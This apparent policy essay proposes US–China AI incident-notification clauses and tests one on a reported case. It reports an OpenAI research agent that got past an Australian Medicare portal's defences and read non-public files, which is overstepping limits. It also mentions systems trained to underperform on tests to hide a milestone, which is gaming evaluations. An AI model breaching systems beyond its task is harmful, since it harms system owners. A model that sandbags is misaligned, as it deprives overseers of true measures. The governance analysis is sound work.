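A few proposals would take effect when AI reaches a certain level of ability or danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) imagines an American-led project to build AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If the project paused training because of an imminent catastrophe, Washington should tell Beijing, ideally with evidence Beijing could verify, and begin work on a non-proliferation treaty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers how governments that have already restricted AI should decide when to relax the restrictions. A long period without incidents would be weak evidence that relaxing them is safe, and someone who wanted to keep them could stage an incident.

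### Harm, or conduct that comes before harm

The experts VOA interviewed disagree about what should trigger a report. Triolo would start with unauthorized access by an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by itself, for instance by browsing websites and running programs. Chan would start with serious harm, and Sisson with unexpected behaviour or a deliberate attack.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response and applies them to ten documented incidents. By these criteria, five needed international coordination, two warranted an alert and three needed neither. The sample is small, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The paper's more useful finding is that existing law mostly applies only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53,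 a 2025 California law, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

Gomez and colleagues want three events to trigger a response before anyone confirms harm: a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its system. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose members must report even a single case of smallpox. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, which summarizes a similar framework, gives two reasons for responding this early: there is little time to intervene, and no single actor can see the whole path from the event to the harm. For example, a developer can often see that weights were stolen but not what the thief later does with the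 model.

A list of this kind also removes much of the judgement from deciding what to report. The 1971 agreement let the state that might be embarrassed by an event decide whether it was serious enough to report. It is easier to establish whether somebody copied a model's weights. Numerical thresholds are just as clear but can be set too high. One threshold in SB 53 is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in damage, and most incidents that two governments might want to discuss would fall far below that.

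Deliberate attacks make it harder to define which incidents must be reported. Gomez and colleagues would escalate cases including a spying campaign in which hackers linked to China used an American model. They ignore the attacker's intent because it usually can't be established in the first hours. But between Washington and Beijing, a notice about that campaign would be an accusation, and Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by states through other channels. They would still cover misuse by criminals and terrorists, which seems right. Of the 370 AI incidents in 2025 that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* cites from a public database, 211 involved malicious actors, so a duty limited to malfunctions would miss more than half.

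### A clause for an agent that enters foreign systems

The following clause is the author's illustration. Neither government has proposed it.

> Each Party shall notify the other when an AI agent operated by a company or public body under its jurisdiction enters a computer system in the other Party's territory without the system owner's permission or the agent operator's instruction. The duty applies if the system belongs to a public body or supports health care, energy, water, finance or communications, whether or not the entry caused harm. Each Party shall require operators to report such an entry to its national centre within 24 hours of finding evidence of it. The centre shall send the other Party a first notice within the next 24 hours and a fuller one within 14 days. All times are in UTC. The first notice shall identify the system and the time of entry, say whether the agent is still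 active, and name a technical contact. It need not describe the model. The receiving centre shall acknowledge the notice within two hours and send a first reply within 24 hours. Sending a notice is not an admission of legal liability. A Party that learns of an unreported entry may demand an explanation, which the other shall give within 72 hours. The Parties shall review late and missing notices every year.

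Under this clause, the operator makes the first judgement, which is mostly a factual one about whether its agent entered a system without permission. No one has to decide whether the incident brought the two countries closer to war. The deadline runs from discovery, since nobody can report an event they don't know about.

The clause's required reply comes from the 1976 protocol, and its yearly review comes from INCSEA. Like the five US–Soviet agreements, the clause sets no penalty for either state, but it makes late notice a breach that the other state can cite.

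Paragraph 1 exempts espionage by leaving out entries that an operator ordered. Neither government would promise to report its own spying, so they would probably never sign a clause without this exemption. But the exemption means that a government caught spying could send a late notice and blame a runaway AI agent, much as an attacker could have called a missile launch an accident.

The channel needs people at both ends who can pick up a message and pass it quickly to the right agencies, according to Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the existing telephone link between the American and Chinese defence ministries require 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow. They suggest that the State Department, which runs the American risk reduction centre, host the US end with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main contact with AI developers.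 In Beijing, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI.

Those who send incident reports and those who receive them would both need practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that grades countries, gives credit for joint exercises with AI scenarios and for signed arrangements to share information on AI risks. The September understanding would presumably not qualify as such an arrangement, because nobody signed it.

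### Testing the clause on the Medicare case

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent first failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then got past the Medicare site's defences and read both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

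Australia and the United States have no such agreement, but suppose that the clause had bound them.

| Event | What happened in 2026 | What the clause would have required |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 18 June | Nothing yet, because nobody knows |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | 12 August at the latest | OpenAI reports to the American centre by 13 August |
| Australia receives a first notice | 10 September, in an email from OpenAI | The American centre sends it by 14 August |
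| An Australian official reads it | 11 September | Acknowledgement within two hours |
| Services Australia, which runs the portal, tells the national signals agency | 15 September | No rule |
| The prime minister's office hears of it | Nine days after the email | No rule |
| Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 22 September | First reply to the American centre within 24 hours |

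The clause clearly covers the case, since the portal belonged to a public body and nobody had told the agent to break in. Under it, Australia would have received notice 27 days earlier. But 55 of the 84 days between the entry and the email passed before 12 August, the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident. The clause would not have shortened that period, which made up about two-thirds of the delay. OpenAI may have known somewhat earlier, in which case the clause would have saved more time.

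A reporting deadline therefore needs to be paired with a standing duty on companies to monitor what their agents do during tests. Article 1 of the 1971 agreement, on safeguards against accidental use, had a similar role. According to Information Age, OpenAI found this incident in a retrospective review of "billions" of runs, so monitoring every run closely as it happens may be expensive.

OpenAI said it had not given notice sooner because it was "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The reason to ask for a short notice first and a full one later is that a company allowed only one report will want to finish its investigation before it writes anything.

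The email went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day and that attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone read it. A staffed centre with an authenticated line would remove most of that delay. But the message then took days to get from one Australian office to another, and a treaty can do little about how a government passes messages internally. Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch also went missing inside the Russian government.

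The figure of 84 days is slightly too high because it mixes two time zones. It counts from 18 June, the American date on which the agent struck, to the Australian date on which the email arrived. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent struck, and the actual gap was just under 83 days. A day hardly matters here, but it would matter under a 24-hour deadline, so the clause specifies UTC.

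The proposed triggers would also treat this case differently. Triolo's would cover it, and so would Sisson's, because the agent behaved unexpectedly during research. Chan's would not, since no hospital closed and there were no large financial losses. Elmgren and Koh's would also exclude it, because they define an incident as an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. The American proposal of September covered only incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Aggregate health statistics probably don't qualify.

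Those narrower triggers are arguably right, since a look at some file names may not be worth a message between governments, and if agents do this often, reporting every case would keep the centres busy with trivia. But Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, still raised the matter at the UN General Assembly and ordered an urgent review. Chinese officials who found an American agent on a ministry's server would be much less inclined to believe that it got there by itself. A sensible compromise might be to send urgent notices only for agents that are still active or have caused damage, and to list the rest weekly.

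### When a government gains by reporting

Whether a government obeys such a clause depends partly on whether it expects to gain by doing so. Suppose it learns that an agent under its jurisdiction has entered a rival's system. If it says nothing, the rival may still discover the entry, with probability *p*, and may then mistake it for a deliberate attack, with probability *q*. Such a mistake would cause both sides a loss *L*. If the rival discovers the entry, the government also loses trust worth *K* for having stayed silent. If the government reports the entry, it gives away information worth *C*, and the rival may still misread the event, with a small probability *r*.

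Reporting is the better choice when

*C* + *rL* < *p*(*qL* + *K*).

The left side is the expected loss from reporting, and the right side is the expected loss from staying silent. The numbers below are invented, with *L* = 1,000, *q* = 0.10 and *r* = 0.01 throughout.

| Situation | *p* | *C* | *K* | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival may well notice | 0.5 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 60 | Report |
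| The rival will probably not notice | 0.2 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 24 | Stay silent |
| The same, with a shorter notice | 0.2 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 24 | Report |
| The same as the second row, but silence is a serious breach | 0.2 | 30 | 140 | 40 | 48 | Report |

A missile launch is the easy case because satellites make *p* nearly 1 and the notice reveals almost nothing. The Medicare entry was closer to the second row, since Australia seems to have learned of it only from OpenAI. Negotiators can't easily change *p*, but they can reduce *C* by limiting what a notice must contain, and raise *K* by making failure to report a breach of a signed agreement.

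They should worry about *r* too. If the rival's suspicion raises *r* to 0.05, the expected loss from reporting in the first row goes from 40 to 80, and the government does better to keep quiet even though the rival may well notice the incident. Routine messages in calm periods might keep *r* low, which is a reason to send them even if each one contains little of interest.

The inequality leaves out the hope that the rival will report its own accidents in return, and using it requires officials to estimate small probabilities, which they can't do accurately. It still shows why a government might report one kind of incident but not another, even if it has a duty to report both.

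### A clause for a milestone in automated AI research

An AI system that could do most of the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of its successors so much that rivals would have little time to react. Two governments could agree now on what they will do when such a system is close. This clause, too, is the author's illustration.

> 1. The Parties shall agree on a secret set of AI research tasks, each of which takes a skilled researcher about a month.
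> 2. Each Party shall require its leading developers to test their strongest systems, including unreleased ones, on these tasks every three months, and to run an extra test when they expect a sudden improvement.
> 3. When a developer's system completes half of the tasks without human help, that developer's Party shall notify the other within seven days. The notice need not name the developer or describe the system.
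> 4. Officials and technical staff of both Parties shall meet within 30 days of the notice to decide whether further measures take effect.

The extra test addresses a weakness of fixed schedules. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS warned the US Commerce Department that quarterly reports could miss a rapid breakthrough and recommended ad hoc reports.

The two governments may find it easier to accept limits that start later, while neither knows who will be ahead by then. Once the milestone arrives, this is no longer true, because the country that is ahead has the most to lose by keeping its word. Paragraph 4 therefore requires only a meeting. A bolder version would list further measures in advance, such as notice of large training runs, and have them begin automatically.

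### Companies hold the facts

The American and Soviet governments owned the missiles and warships that their agreements covered, but private companies build and run most of the AI systems in question, and their governments may know little about an incident until a company tells them. Gomez and colleagues argue that developers can see most hazards before anyone else and have the least incentive to report them. In the inequality, most of *L* falls on the two countries and hardly any on the company, so the company weighs the embarrassment of reporting against whatever penalty its own government would impose for not reporting.

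Triolo argues that each country needs domestic reporting rules first. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since passed SB 53, but a state law with a high threshold is a weak basis for an international duty. If Beijing learns more from its companies than Washington does from American ones, the same international duty will burden the two governments unequally.

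Elmgren and Koh would not wait for mature domestic systems before negotiating a channel, because negotiation also takes time. That is reasonable for a voluntary channel, but a government that accepted a binding duty without a domestic reporting law would be promising to report things it has no right to be told. It could gather some information from employees, and IAPS recommended a voluntary way for staff and outsiders to report to the Commerce Department. Incidents involving models that anyone can download and run at home would be hard to learn about, because there may be no company to ask.

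### Nobody can watch a training run from orbit

Satellites can detect an unannounced missile launch, but a training run produces no comparable signal. They may show a large data centre, but not what its computers are calculating.

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to deal with this by having its parties monitor one another with their own intelligence systems, promise not to hide activity from that monitoring, protect whistleblowers and allow inspections of suspicious sites. That might work, but it would be a far more demanding agreement than any of the five between Washington and Moscow, none of which provided for inspections.

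The agent clause needs less of this, because an agent that enters a foreign system may leave traces that the owner can find. In this respect an intrusion is more like a collision at sea than a training run, although Australia's experience shows that a victim can take a long time to notice. The milestone clause has no such check, so a government could conceal a test result indefinitely. The other side would have no more chance of proving the concealment than Moscow had of detecting a false alarm on an American computer.

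### There is no agreed measure of a milestone

It is much harder to agree on when AI has automated research than on whether a missile has left its silo. A system's score on a set of tasks depends on the tools and computing time its developers give it, and on what they count as human help. A developer could also distort the score by training the system to do badly on purpose, or by letting test tasks meant to stay secret leak into its training data.

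It is also unclear who would run the test. The Asia Society's Center for China Analysis lists nine American bodies that help govern the most advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for evaluating models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a similar problem in China. Gomez and colleagues warn more generally that a framework that sets triggers before it has definitions and data will look complete but be impossible to operate.

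An imperfect measure can still be useful, though. The 1988 agreement never defined an ICBM, and this caused little public difficulty until Russia fired the Oreshnik in 2024. If both sides chose even a crude test in advance, they would at least be answering the same question. If the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects goes ahead, technical staff could use it as a starting point. They would probably have to replace the test's tasks often as AI systems improved.

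### A report tells a rival something

Notice of a test launch gives away very little, but notice that an agent broke into a protected system reveals roughly what the agent can do, and notice of a research milestone reveals who is ahead. American companies have a particular reason to be careful about what they disclose. According to The Straits Times, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms on 8 September 2026 of copying the outputs of American models to improve their own, and Beijing rejected the charge.

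A partial solution is to make the notice less specific, as negotiators did in 1988 with the launch areas of submarines. The agent clause likewise leaves out the model's design and instructions. Most of what remains is information the victim needs about its own system to repair it. Both governments could also keep notices confidential, as Washington and Moscow do.

Blurring doesn't help with the milestone clause, since the secret is the fact that somebody has reached the milestone. If the leading country reports it, its rival may be alarmed into taking more risks to catch up. The leading country might still report if it fears that the rival will overestimate its progress, or if it wants to slow down and needs the other side to do the same. The second motive resembles the one in *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project*, where Washington has already paused. Without some such motive, a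 government would probably find an excuse to send nothing.

### Events may outrun the officials

Cold War leaders could take hours over decisions that AI may force leaders to make in seconds, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026). This overstates the time Cold War leaders had, because a missile warning could leave a president only minutes. Still, an AI agent can act many times in the minute an official needs to read a message about it, so a notice due within 24 hours would not stop the agent.

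A notice can still affect what people do next. If a hospital's computers fail in Shanghai, the most dangerous decision may be how Beijing responds, and officials could spend hours or days on it. A message in the first hour, saying that an American company had lost control of an AI agent and was shutting it down, could reach them before they decide. For the centres to send one that quickly, their governments would have to approve the wording in advance, as with the ATOM codes. The centres' technical staff would also need a direct line to the people who can switch the agent off.

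In the Medicare case almost all the delay came from people, so faster procedures would have helped at every stage.

This reply fails if software also controls the response. A defence system that strikes back at an intruder's network by itself could turn one agent's mistake into an exchange of attacks before a notice from either centre reached officials. The two governments would then need rules on what such systems may do without a person's approval. Even with people in charge, relations may already be too bad for a notice to help. Exercises described in War on the Rocks suggest that confidence-building measures may not work once a crisis is fully under way.
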